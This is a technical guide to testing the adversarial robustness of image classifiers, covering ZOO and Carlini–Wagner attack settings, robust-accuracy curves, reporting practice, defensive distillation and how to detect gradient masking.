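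By default, Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* uses nearly the same settings as the flower example, with 20 iterations, one coordinate per iteration, ten search steps and h = 0.2. These may work for a table with a few columns and two classes, which is the kind of data the software is set up for by default. On a flattened digit, each search step can change at most 20 of the 784 pixels.

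More search steps do not fix this, because the code published by Holistic AI resets the perturbation and Adam's averages to zero at the start of each step. Ten search steps are therefore ten separate attempts with 20 pixels each, and the program keeps the best one. ART uses one step by default. If that number is raised, each step still needs enough iterations to succeed by itself.

Early stopping can cut Holistic AI's attempts even shorter. With 20 iterations, the code checks the loss every second iteration and ends the search step unless the loss has fallen by at least 0.01%. So a step can end after three randomly drawn pixels, which often lie in the empty margin around a digit.

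The same code has a flaw that affects the distances. In every iteration, it adds the whole stored perturbation to an input that already contains the earlier additions. If the attack raises a value by 0.01 in the first iteration, that value ends up 0.2 higher after 20 iterations, even if the attack never picks it again. If the attack picks a different pixel in each of the 20 iterations, the L2 distance could reach about 0.54, well short of the mean of 1.50 that ZOO needed on MNIST. With a higher learning rate or more iterations, values can leave the valid range, so testers should check the range before counting a success.

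### Choosing the difference step h

The original h = 0.0001 is a sensible choice for a smooth network that returns unrounded probabilities, but it is too small for a model whose output changes in jumps.

Suppose a service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, and its two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. Raising one pixel's value widens the gap between that class's logit and the other class's at a rate of 2, so the attack should measure a slope of 2.

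| h | Returned probability, pixel raised | Returned probability, pixel lowered | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.901 | 0.899 | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.909 | 0.891 | 2.0 |

With h = 0.0001, the true probabilities differ by about 0.00004, and rounding removes the difference. The estimated slope is then zero, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged. With h = 0.003, the estimated slope has the right sign but is 85% too large. With h = 0.05, the returned probabilities differ by 18 rounding units, and the estimate is almost exact. A practical rule is to choose h large enough that an influential pixel changes the output by at least ten rounding units.

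Decision trees need a large h for a related reason. A tree compares pixels with fixed thresholds, and its output changes only when a pixel crosses one. If a pixel is at 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, any h below 0.2 gives an estimated slope of zero. The ART notebook uses h = 0.25 on MNIST, which compares the outputs at 0.05 and 0.55 and so crosses the threshold. The resulting estimate gives the attack a direction, although the tree has no true slope. The notebook's model averages only ten trees, so many pixels will still show no effect.

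A large h makes the slope estimate less accurate on a smooth network because it averages over a wide range, and it produces invalid pixel values near black or white. With h = 0.25, the lowered copy of a black pixel is −0.25. If the model's interface clips this to zero, the two copies are only half as far apart as the formula assumes, so the estimated slope is about half its true size. This affects ZOO-ADAM fairly little because its first steps depend mostly on the slope's sign.

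Someone testing their own network can check h by comparing a hundred estimated slopes with those from backpropagation. A tester without access to the weights can instead estimate each slope twice, with h and with 2h. The two estimates should roughly agree, and few should be exactly zero.

### Finding a large enough budget

The following procedure is a judgement based on the evidence above. It assumes ZOO-ADAM with 128 coordinates per iteration and a step size of 0.01.

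1. Count the coordinates that the attack can change, with resizing and importance sampling turned off.
2. Choose h with the slope check above.
3. Set nine search steps from c = 0.01. Start with 3,000 iterations for digits and 1,000 for small colour photographs, as in the original experiment. For other image sizes, keep the number of visits per coordinate about the same.
4. Let a search step stop early only after about ten visits per coordinate without progress. That is 60 iterations on MNIST and 240 on CIFAR-10.
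5. Attack 50 correctly classified images, then double the iterations and attack the same images again.
6. Keep doubling until the mean distance falls by less than 2% and the longer run fools no additional images.

The comparison in step 6 should cover only images on which both runs succeeded. Suppose the shorter run succeeds on 48 images with a mean distance of 1.50, and the longer run matches those distances and also succeeds on two harder images at a distance of 3.0 each. The longer run is better, but its overall mean is higher, at 1.56.

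Doubling the iterations twice on CIFAR-10, from 1,000 to 4,000, raises the limit from 2.3 million queries per image to 9.3 million, and attacking all nine wrong classes multiplies that by nine. If the budget runs out while the distances are still falling, the tester should report the distances as unconverged or switch to a black-box attack that needs fewer queries.

The report should give the mean and maximum number of queries the attack used per image, because early stopping can keep both far below the limit. It should also list the finite-difference constant h, the step size, the number of coordinates per iteration, the visits per coordinate, the search steps and the stopping rule. Failed attacks should be counted separately and left out of the mean distance.

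## Turning perturbation distances into accuracy figures

To get an accuracy figure from a fixed-budget attack, the tester runs the attack within ε, classifies the altered images and counts the correct labels. The same procedure with Carlini–Wagner or ZOO should give a figure near 0% for any model, because neither attack limits the distance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences by Carlini and others, points out that an attack without a limit can always succeed eventually, if only by turning the image into a real example of another class. Accuracy under these unlimited attacks is therefore almost useless for measuring a model's robustness.

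A figure well above 0% usually means the attack stopped too early. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, the failures of ART's attack alone would have given one defended network an accuracy of 39%, but Foolbox's version of the same attack reduced it to 0%.

A published evaluation of AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers, reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by 2.0. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so no pixel can change by more than 1.0, and changes of that size are enough to turn any picture into any other. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% with changes of at most 0.25.

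### From distances to a curve

The remedy is to keep the distance for each image and apply the limit afterwards:

robust accuracy at ε = images with a distance greater than ε / all images tested

An image that the model already misclassifies has a distance of zero. If the attack fails on an image, the distance is unknown, so it is treated as infinite and the image stays in the total.

Suppose a tester attacks ten images. The model misclassifies one before the attack starts, and the other nine have minimum distances of 0.12, 0.21, 0.28, 0.35, 0.44, 0.58, 0.73, 0.95 and 1.40.

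| ε | Distances greater than ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All nine | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.28, 0.35, 0.44, 0.58, 0.73, 0.95, 1.40 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.58, 0.73, 0.95, 1.40 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 10% |

Repeating the count for every ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve. It starts at the clean accuracy of 90% at ε = 0, drops by ten points at the distance for each of the nine attacked images, and reaches zero at 1.40. The median distance is 0.44. One run of a minimum-norm attack is enough for the whole curve, since the tester only has to sort the distances. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε, or a search for the smallest ε that works on each image.

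The curve should extend far enough to the right to reach 0%. If it levels off at 8%, the attack failed on 8% of the images. No model can have above-chance accuracy at an L2 distance of 14 on MNIST or 27.7 on CIFAR-10, because those distances are enough to turn every pixel of any image mid-grey, and a classifier can only guess when every image is the same. On MNIST, a median perturbation above 9 can't be right either, because *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* puts the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label below 9.

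Errors in the distances carry over into the accuracy. If the attack's distances are 20% too large on all nine images, the tester measures 80% at ε = 0.25, 50% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0, each ten points too high. Real errors can be much larger. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares L2 attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five values of ε each. Robust accuracy under Carlini–Wagner was on average 9.7 points higher than under the best attack for each case, and in one case 65.4 points higher. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), the median distance for one adversarially trained MNIST network was 3.24 with Carlini–Wagner and 1.15 with the paper's own attack. At ε = 2, more than half of the images would withstand Carlini–Wagner, but fewer than half would withstand the paper's attack. Reports should therefore state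 which attack produced an accuracy figure.

A tester who has run both Carlini–Wagner and ZOO should take the smaller distance for each image before drawing the robust accuracy curve. Suppose Carlini–Wagner finds distances of 0.30 and 0.62 for two images, and ZOO finds 0.55 and 0.48. At ε = 0.5, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. The smaller distances are 0.30 and 0.48, so the combined robust accuracy is 0%.

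### Two models whose curves cross

The model above is model A. A second model, B, also misclassifies one of the ten images, and its other nine distances are 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.45, 0.46, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 | 70% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 40% | 30% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1.0 | 10% | 0% |
| Median distance, nine images | 0.44 | 0.46 |
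| Mean distance, nine images | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Success rate with no limit | 100% | 100% |

B is more robust at small perturbations and A at large ones. The curves cross at about ε = 0.47, so readers would choose a different model depending on whether a report gave accuracy only at ε = 0.25 or only at ε = 0.5. The ranking also depends on whether the models are compared by mean or median distance.

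The ranking of real networks can also change with ε, the largest perturbation allowed. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. Under L∞ changes of up to 1/255, an adversarially trained network had the highest robust accuracy, 62%, while one trained with a loss designed for provable robustness had 57%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had only 8%, and the other had 27%. Their L2 curves, made with Foolbox's Carlini–Wagner attack, also crossed several times. Scionis and colleagues (2026) found that rankings of larger models change with ε as well.

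Reporting accuracy at two or three values of ε helps, but the ranking of two classifiers can still depend on which values are chosen. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of ε values with no values in common, there are two classifiers such that the first is more accurate under attack at every value on one list and less accurate at every value on the other. Two of the networks they tested had been trained to resist a particular ε, and their curves bent at about that value. They worried that training may have pushed the distances just past the limit that testers were going to use. Model B shows a similar pattern, with all its distances between 0.31 and 0.60.

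The comparison is easier when one curve lies entirely below another, and a short test may be enough. Scionis and colleagues suggest first attacking the new model with a small computation budget and comparing its curve with the full result for the old model. More computation can only lower the new model's curve, so if it is already below the old one, the tester can reject the new model. If the new model looks better after a short run, the tester can't yet conclude that it is, because a longer run may lower its curve further.

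### What each measure leaves out

The attack success rate is the least informative of the usual measures when there is no limit on distance, since it should be 100%. With a limit it becomes useful, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that it depends heavily on the ε that the tester chose. Papers also calculate it differently. Cinà and colleagues divide by all images and count those already misclassified as successes, while *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the correctly classified images only. For model A at ε = 0.5, the first method gives 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the second gives 5 out of 9, or 56%. Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives 44%, which is not the robust accuracy. The right conversion is

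robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate on correctly classified images)

which gives 0.9 × 4/9 = 40%.

The mean distance depends heavily on the images that are hardest to attack. If model A's largest distance were 14 instead of 1.40, the mean would rise from 0.56 to 1.96, although the other eight images would be as fragile as before. The area under the curve has the same weakness because it equals the mean distance over all ten images, with the misclassified one counted as zero. This value is 0.51 for model A.

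Such outliers don't affect the median, but neither do real changes away from the middle. If model A's four smallest distances all fell to 0.01, the median would still be 0.44, while robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 would drop from 70% to 50%.

Robust accuracy at a single ε has the clearest meaning, but it doesn't show how far an image's perturbation distance exceeds ε. At ε = 0.5, distances of 0.52 and 5.2 both count as robust.

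The mean distance over successful attacks is the most misleading summary, because it falls when an attack fails on the hardest images. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this mean the conditional average distortion and reports it with the success rate, since a failed attack has no distance to average. Suppose an attack on model A fails on the three hardest images. The mean over the six successes is 0.33 instead of 0.56, which makes the model look weaker, but the 67% success rate makes it look stronger.

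In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses, the attack's success rate with the probability difference fell from 80% for the easiest target to 18% for the hardest. The mean distance also fell, from 4.55 to 2.93, which makes harder targets look closer. With the logit difference, the attack never failed, and the mean distance rose from 1.94 to 6.03.

Failures affect the median less. Counting the three failures as infinite distances still gives a median of 0.44 for the nine. This works as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images and the images it fails on are not the fragile ones.

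For most tests, the best summary is the curve, together with the median and the robust accuracy at a few values of ε chosen in advance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* adds a second curve, which plots accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. If accuracy at the chosen ε is still falling where this second curve ends, the attack needed more iterations or queries.

### Choices that change the figure

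**Pixel scale.** Dividing a distance on the 0-to-255 scale by 255 converts it to the 0-to-1 scale, so 112.2 becomes 0.44. A tester who skips this conversion and applies ε = 0.5 to model A will count all nine attacked images as robust and report 90% accuracy instead of 40%. With pixels from −1 to 1, distances are twice as large as on the 0-to-1 scale, and skipping the conversion gives 70%.

Many programs also normalise images before passing them to the network, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a pixel distance of 0.5 becomes 2.0. Colour images often have a different standard deviation for each channel, in which case no single factor converts the distance. The safe method is to convert both images back to ordinary pixel values and measure the distance between those. A program's log may also give the squared distance, which the attack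 minimises, so a distance of 0.44 would appear as 0.19.

**Misclassified images.** Leaving out the image that model A misclassifies before the attack raises its robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 from 40% to 44%. Counting that image's distance as zero lowers the mean distance from 0.56 to 0.51 and the median from 0.44 to about 0.40. If 20% of the distances for Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network were zeros, leaving them out would raise the mean from 0.17 to about 0.21.

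Robust accuracy treats any wrong label as an error, so distances from a single random target make the curve too high. The tester should either run an untargeted attack or keep the smallest distance over all nine wrong classes. A targeted run that misses its target but still produces a misclassified image also counts as a success. One of the attacks on AI-Guardian reached its chosen class only 92% of the time but reduced accuracy to 0%.

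The label and the distance should both come from the rounded image, since rounding can undo a small perturbation. Rounding also adds a little distance. If the rounding error is 0.06 and unrelated to the perturbation, a CIFAR-10 distance of 0.17 becomes about √(0.17² + 0.06²) = 0.18.

If 50 of 100 images survive the attack, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval is 50% plus or minus 9.8 points, or roughly 40 to 60%. At the same survival rate, the margin is 6.9 points with 200 images and 3.1 with 1,000. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If none of 100 images survives, true robust accuracy could still be as high as about 3%. Ten images are enough only for a worked example, since 4 survivors out of 10 give a 95% interval of 12 to 74%.

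Testing two models on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because only the images on which they differ matter. Suppose that at the chosen ε, eight images survive only on the first model and two survive only on the second. If the models were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the first model is more robust. None of these intervals accounts for the error from a weak attack, which always makes a model look more robust than it is.

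### Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 distances don't compare

Carlini and Wagner report a mean L2 distance to the easiest target of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. With ε = 0.5, the reference value that Scionis and colleagues use for L2 on CIFAR-10, the attack could fail on at most 34% of the CIFAR-10 images, since a larger share would push the mean above 0.17. It would probably fail on most of the MNIST digits. A table of both accuracy figures would make the MNIST model look robust and the CIFAR-10 model look fragile, though neither had any defence.

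Image size is part of the problem. A CIFAR-10 photograph has about four times as many values as an MNIST digit, so the same change to every value gives an L2 distance about twice as large. Carlini and Wagner give a similar warning about L0 attacks, which count changed pixels. Their L0 attack had to change ten times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST, but ImageNet pictures have 114 times as many pixels.

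Dividing the L2 distance by the square root of the number of pixel values would correct for image size but not for content. Risse and colleagues measured the distance from images to the nearest image of another class, which ranged from 3.03 to 10.18 on MNIST and from 3.61 to 18.57 on CIFAR-10. The mean perturbation was 45% of the smallest such distance on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. This ratio gives a better sense of scale than the raw distance, but it isn't a measure of robustness that can be compared across datasets, because two photographs can have very different pixel values and show almost the same thing. Models are best compared on the same images from one dataset.

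### A reporting template

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one line per image, giving the image's index, original label, label after the attack and distance. Anyone can then calculate all the measures above. The template below fits the other details to report on one page, with invented entries for a small CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, link to the weights, and any preprocessing or defence |
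| Images | First 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Clean accuracy | 80.0% |
| Attack | Carlini–Wagner L2, white-box, all nine wrong classes, closest result kept |
| Software | Library, version and any changes to the code |
| Settings | Initial c 0.001, 9 search steps, 10,000 iterations each, learning rate 0.01, κ = 0, early stopping off, no restarts |
| Extra settings for ZOO | Difference step h, coordinates per iteration, visits per coordinate, mean and maximum queries |
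| Distance | L2 on pixels from 0 to 1, measured after rounding, labels checked again |
| Counting rule | Already misclassified = 0, failed attack = infinite, both included in the total |
| Failed attacks | 0 of 800 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 56% ± 3.1 points |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 | 23% ± 2.6 points |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 2% ± 0.9 points |
| Median distance | 0.17 over the 800 correctly classified images |
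| Curve | Plotted from ε = 0 until it reaches 0% |
| Convergence check | Twice the iterations on 100 images lowered the mean distance by 0.6% |

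## Telling real robustness from a failed attack

A high robustness–perturbation curve can mean that adversarial examples are far from the original images, or that the attack failed to find the near ones. Defensive distillation is a useful example because Carlini and Wagner worked out in detail why earlier attacks failed on it.

### How defensive distillation changes a network

Distillation began as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size and adds a constant T, called the temperature, to the softmax function:

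pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, with the temperature set high, for example to 100.
2. Run the training images through the teacher at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, still at the high temperature.
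4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The last step stops many attacks. While the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network has to learn logits about 100 times as large to reach the same probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the softmax no longer scales them down. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image. The mean sum was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

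Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a lead of 4 logits, so the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the lead to 400 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero. The slope of the probability also rounds to zero, so an attack that relies on that slope can't tell which way to change the image.

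Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so every image keeps its label and every adversarial example is still misclassified. If distillation only scaled the logits, it would add no robustness.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

The best-known figures for the defence come from JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most influence the output. On MNIST, its success rate fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. This version of JSMA used the probabilities, so it was affected by the rounding described above.

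The same rounding stopped DeepFool and the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which uses an optimiser called L-BFGS. Carlini and Wagner repaired the L-BFGS attack either by giving it their logit-difference loss or by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which undoes the scaling. Neither repair changes the network's weights, so the defence had only kept the attack from finding adversarial examples that already existed.

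Even a second version of JSMA that uses the logits fails on distilled networks, because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. It will not change a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the same change raises the logit of a very unlikely class by 15, and larger logits make this problem worse.

The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the method failed on distilled MNIST-style networks when it used those networks' gradients, but succeeded at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 when it used gradients from an undistilled substitute. The paper's hypothesis is that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training images, while the substitute still has usable gradients there.

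### Did distillation help at all?

The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image, for both datasets and every choice of target. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". Their mean L2 distances support this conclusion more strongly for MNIST than for CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 1.36 | 1.7 | 25% |
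| MNIST, random target | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, hardest target | 2.60 | 2.9 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.17 | 0.36 | 112% |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 0.51 | 0.92 | 80% |

A second experiment on MNIST supports this conclusion. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one. The correlation between temperature and the mean distance to the adversarial examples was −0.05, so raising the temperature had no visible effect on that distance, even though it had cut JSMA's success rate almost to zero. The 25% increase is also not much larger than the differences that Rony and colleagues found when they retrained the same ordinary networks.

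On CIFAR-10, the mean distance to the easiest target doubled, so the paper's description of the attack as doing "slightly worse" is hard to justify. A difference in clean accuracy can't explain the doubling. Leaving out the images that the ordinary network misclassifies without an attack raises that network's mean only to about 0.21. The distilled network's mean of 0.36 would still be about 70% higher, even if that network classified every image correctly.

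Part of the increase could come from the attack, since both figures are upper bounds. Larger logits call for a smaller constant c. In the earlier two-pixel binary search example, multiplying the logits by 100 lowers the smallest working c from 0.08 to 0.0008, and an attack that starts well above that tends to overshoot. The experiment cannot show how much of the increase is a real gain in robustness. Either way, the perturbations remained tiny, since 0.36 spread evenly changes each colour value by less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Distillation may have made the CIFAR-10 network somewhat harder to fool, but not nearly as hard as the 0.5% success rate had suggested.

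### What ZOO meets on a distilled network

ZOO's loss equals the Carlini–Wagner loss only when the probabilities are exact, and on a distilled network they are not. If the network gives an image a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, the untargeted loss is 0 − (−∞), or plus infinity, because Chen and colleagues define log 0 as minus infinity. Raising or lowering one pixel by 0.0001 does not change these probabilities, so the slope estimate subtracts infinity from infinity, which a computer records as "not a number". That value would stay in Adam's running average and spread to the pixel, then to every later prediction.

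Programs avoid this by adding a tiny number inside the logarithm. Su, Zhang and colleagues did so in *Adversarial Survey* (2018), a code collection whose lead authors include Huan Zhang, one of ZOO's inventors. Its program is a white-box attack that can use the same log-probability loss, and it computes

log(F(x)ᵧ + 10⁻³⁰) − log(F(x)ᵢ + 10⁻³⁰)

where y is the correct class and i the most probable wrong one. For the image above this gives 0 − (−69.1) = 69.1. The guard prevents the crash but doesn't bring back the lost information. A ZOO attack with this guard would get 69.1 from both shifted copies, so its estimated slope would be exactly zero. Raising c doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is still zero. All the binary search steps would fail with the image unchanged, and a careless report would call the model robust at every distance.

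The guard also means that ZOO measures a nonzero slope only when the correct class leads by less than about 69 logits. On a network whose logits are 100 times their normal size, this corresponds to an ordinary lead of 0.69, or a probability of about two thirds for the correct class in a two-class problem. ZOO could therefore make progress only on images the network was already unsure about. Holistic AI's version, which compares raw probabilities, would have a constant loss of 1 and therefore also a zero slope.

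Someone who owns the model can fix this by computing each log-probability directly from the logits, which standard software can do without rounding small probabilities to zero. Dividing the logits by T first also works. An outsider who sees only rounded probabilities can do neither and needs another kind of black-box attack. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* reports one with a "considerable" success rate on distilled networks.

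The white-box attack can have the same problem. In IBM's *ZOO Attack*, the code published with the ZOO paper, the example command for Carlini–Wagner turns on an option that makes the attack use logits. Without that option, the attack presumably uses probabilities instead, and both attacks could then fail on a distilled network for the same reason.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues give defensive distillation as a typical example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye and colleagues, 2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee, and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

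*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, sorts the causes into three groups:

- **Shattered gradients.** Some step in the model has no usable derivative, or the software computes a wrong one. Rounding the pixels before classification is an example.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The model or its preprocessing draws random numbers, so the gradient changes from one pass to the next.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** These often arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row and feeds each output into the next pass.

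Masking can be deliberate or accidental, and a model can have both masking and real robustness. A tester therefore needs to find out how much of the measured robust accuracy would remain under an attack that gets around the masking.

### Reading the two attacks together

Running Carlini–Wagner and ZOO on the same images is a simple test for gradient masking, because only Carlini–Wagner depends on backpropagation. In the table, an attack "succeeds" if it finds adversarial examples for nearly all the images, however far those examples are from the originals.

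| Result | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed, at similar distances | The gradients are usable, though both attacks may have missed a closer example | Small distances show that the model is not robust. For large ones, try restarts, more iterations and a transfer test |
| Only Carlini–Wagner succeeds | Rounded probabilities, a difference step h that is too small, too few visits per coordinate, or random outputs | Count the slopes that are exactly zero, raise h, double the iterations |
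| Only ZOO succeeds | Gradient masking, or a mistake in the white-box set-up | Compare backpropagated slopes with estimated ones, then try a second library |
| Neither succeeds | Both attacks failed, since a large enough perturbation can always change the label | Run the same code on an undefended model, then do a transfer test |

If only Carlini–Wagner succeeds, the model is still as fragile as its adversarial examples show. ZOO's failure is evidence only about attackers who are limited to ZOO.

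The most informative result is when ZOO succeeds and Carlini–Wagner fails. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has and more, so it should never do worse. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this pattern a strong indication that a defence is obscuring its gradients. If the white-box attack does badly and the black-box attack does only moderately well, the paper attributes the result to a mixture of masking and real improvement. For example, suppose robust accuracy at some ε is 80% under Carlini–Wagner and 50% under ZOO. The true robust accuracy is then at most 50%, and some of that may be real robustness.

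Before concluding that the model caused the attack to fail, the tester should rule out mistakes in the attack setup. Leaving the softmax in place or starting pure black pixels at minus infinity can make Carlini–Wagner fail on a normal network. The slope comparison recommended earlier for choosing h also checks for gradient masking. If backpropagation gives zero where the estimates are clearly not zero, something in the model is blocking the gradient.

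*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) uses a similar comparison to support its revised form of distillation. White-box attacks fooled its MNIST networks about as often as attacks transferred from a substitute with the same architecture and training data. The paper presents this as support for design choices meant to prevent masking, but calls its evaluation preliminary. Equal success rates are reassuring, but two equally weak attacks could also produce them.

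### Why agreement does not prove a minimum

When Carlini–Wagner and ZOO return nearly the same distance, the two results do not independently confirm each other, because both attacks start at the original image and minimise the same sum by moving downhill.

Suppose an image has adversarial examples in two directions. The correct class's lead falls steadily to the right and reaches zero at a distance of 0.3, while to the left it rises slightly before dropping to zero at 0.2. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses backpropagation to compute the slope at the image, which points it to the right. ZOO gets the same slope by comparing two copies of the image that differ by 0.0002. Both attacks therefore return the same distance, 0.3, which is 50% larger than the true minimum of 0.2.

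In the earlier experiments, ZOO-ADAM and Carlini–Wagner nearly matched on the small MNIST network, but on an even smaller network a verifier often found adversarial examples at much smaller distances than Carlini–Wagner did. Agreement between the two attacks rules out many faults in the gradients but not a bad starting direction, so an attack built on a different principle gives better evidence.

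### A model on which five versions of one attack disagree

One of the CIFAR-10 models in the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues obscures its gradients with a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which values are kept. The output then jumps, and the gradient on one side of the jump gives little information about the other side.

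The benchmark's success rates include images that the model already misclassifies. On this model, an attack that made one forward pass and no backward passes scored 34.5%, which is presumably the error rate on unmodified images. The last column below excludes those images.

| Carlini–Wagner implementation | Forward and backward passes | Success, all images | Success, correctly classified images |
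|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 480 + 1,519 | 36.9% | 4% |
| Torchattacks | 163 + 163 | 51.4% | 26% |
| CleverHans | 1,000 + 1,000 | 59.8% | 39% |
| AdvLib | 921 + 920 | 94.8% | 92% |
| Foolbox | 301 + 301 | 99.3% | 99% |

A tester using ART would have reported that 63% of all images survived an attack with no distance limit, almost as many as the model classified correctly before the attack. With Foolbox, fewer than 1% survived. All five versions worked on the undefended model, so checking them on an ordinary network would not have revealed the problem.

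More computation alone was not enough either. CleverHans used its full allowance of passes and failed on most of the correctly classified images, while Foolbox needed fewer than a third as many passes. But Foolbox's examples were not especially close to the original images. AdvLib failed more often than Foolbox but had a higher optimality score, 79.0 against 67.3.

Results for other attacks reveal the masking. The fast gradient method, which takes one step along the gradient, fooled the model on 99.1% of the images when the benchmark searched for a suitable step length. A one-step attack should not do better than an attack that can take a thousand steps. Foolbox's version of DeepFool succeeded on every image, but its optimality score was 0.9 out of 100, so its perturbations were very large. A 100% success rate shows that an attack can get past the masking, but not that its perturbations are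 close to the smallest that would work.

### Transfer tests and the confidence margin

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, so a tester can attack an undefended model and try the resulting examples on the defended one. Masked gradients in the defended model don't interfere, because the attack never uses them. Carlini and Wagner argue that any real defence must break this transfer, because otherwise an attacker could make the examples on a model that is easier to attack.

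With κ = 0, the attack stops at the undefended model's boundary, and the second model's boundary is usually somewhere else. A larger κ makes transfer more likely. Carlini and Wagner measured this effect for κ from 0 to 40, using two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%.

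When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40, compared with κ = 20 between undefended networks. A test that stopped at 20 would have left some images looking robust. Trying a range such as 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 is safer because it shows whether the transfer rate is still rising at the end.

These values depend on the scale of the logits. If the undefended model's logits are ten times as large as those in the MNIST experiment, a margin of 20 is equivalent to a margin of 2 in that experiment. The tester should run the same adversarial examples on a second undefended model as a control. If they don't transfer to that model, their failure on the defended one isn't evidence of robustness.

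Every successful transfer is an adversarial example for the defended model, so its distance belongs in the per-image results. This distance will usually be well above the minimum, because κ enlarges the perturbation.

When the program in *Adversarial Survey* uses log-probabilities, its loss omits κ, but its success check still subtracts κ from the target class's probability. With κ above 1, the target class can never have the highest score, so the program records no successes. Transfer tests should use its logit setting.

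### Warning signs and checks

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that masking, and not robustness, is behind a good result:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no distance limit still fails on some images.
- Random noise turns up adversarial examples that the attack missed.
- Allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate.

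The k-Winners-Take-All model shows at least the one-step and no-limit signs under ART's Carlini–Wagner attack, and even one sign is a good reason to distrust a result. But a model can show none of the five signs and still be masking its gradients, so their absence is only mildly reassuring. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the signs do not cover every case of masking.

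Other guides look at the attack's own behaviour. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that more iterations no longer change the result. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues (2022) developed six indicators that automatically detect problems such as missing gradients and unfinished optimisation. According to Cinà and colleagues, Pintor's group showed that some programs return the last image of a run even when an earlier one was better.

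The most useful record for Carlini–Wagner and ZOO is a plot of distance and the loss f against iteration number for perhaps ten images on which the attack failed.

| What the plot shows | Probable fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| f is constant from the first iteration and the distance stays at zero | The slope is zero | Use logits, raise h, or look for a rounding step in the model |
| f is still falling when the run ends | Too few iterations | Double them until the result stops changing |
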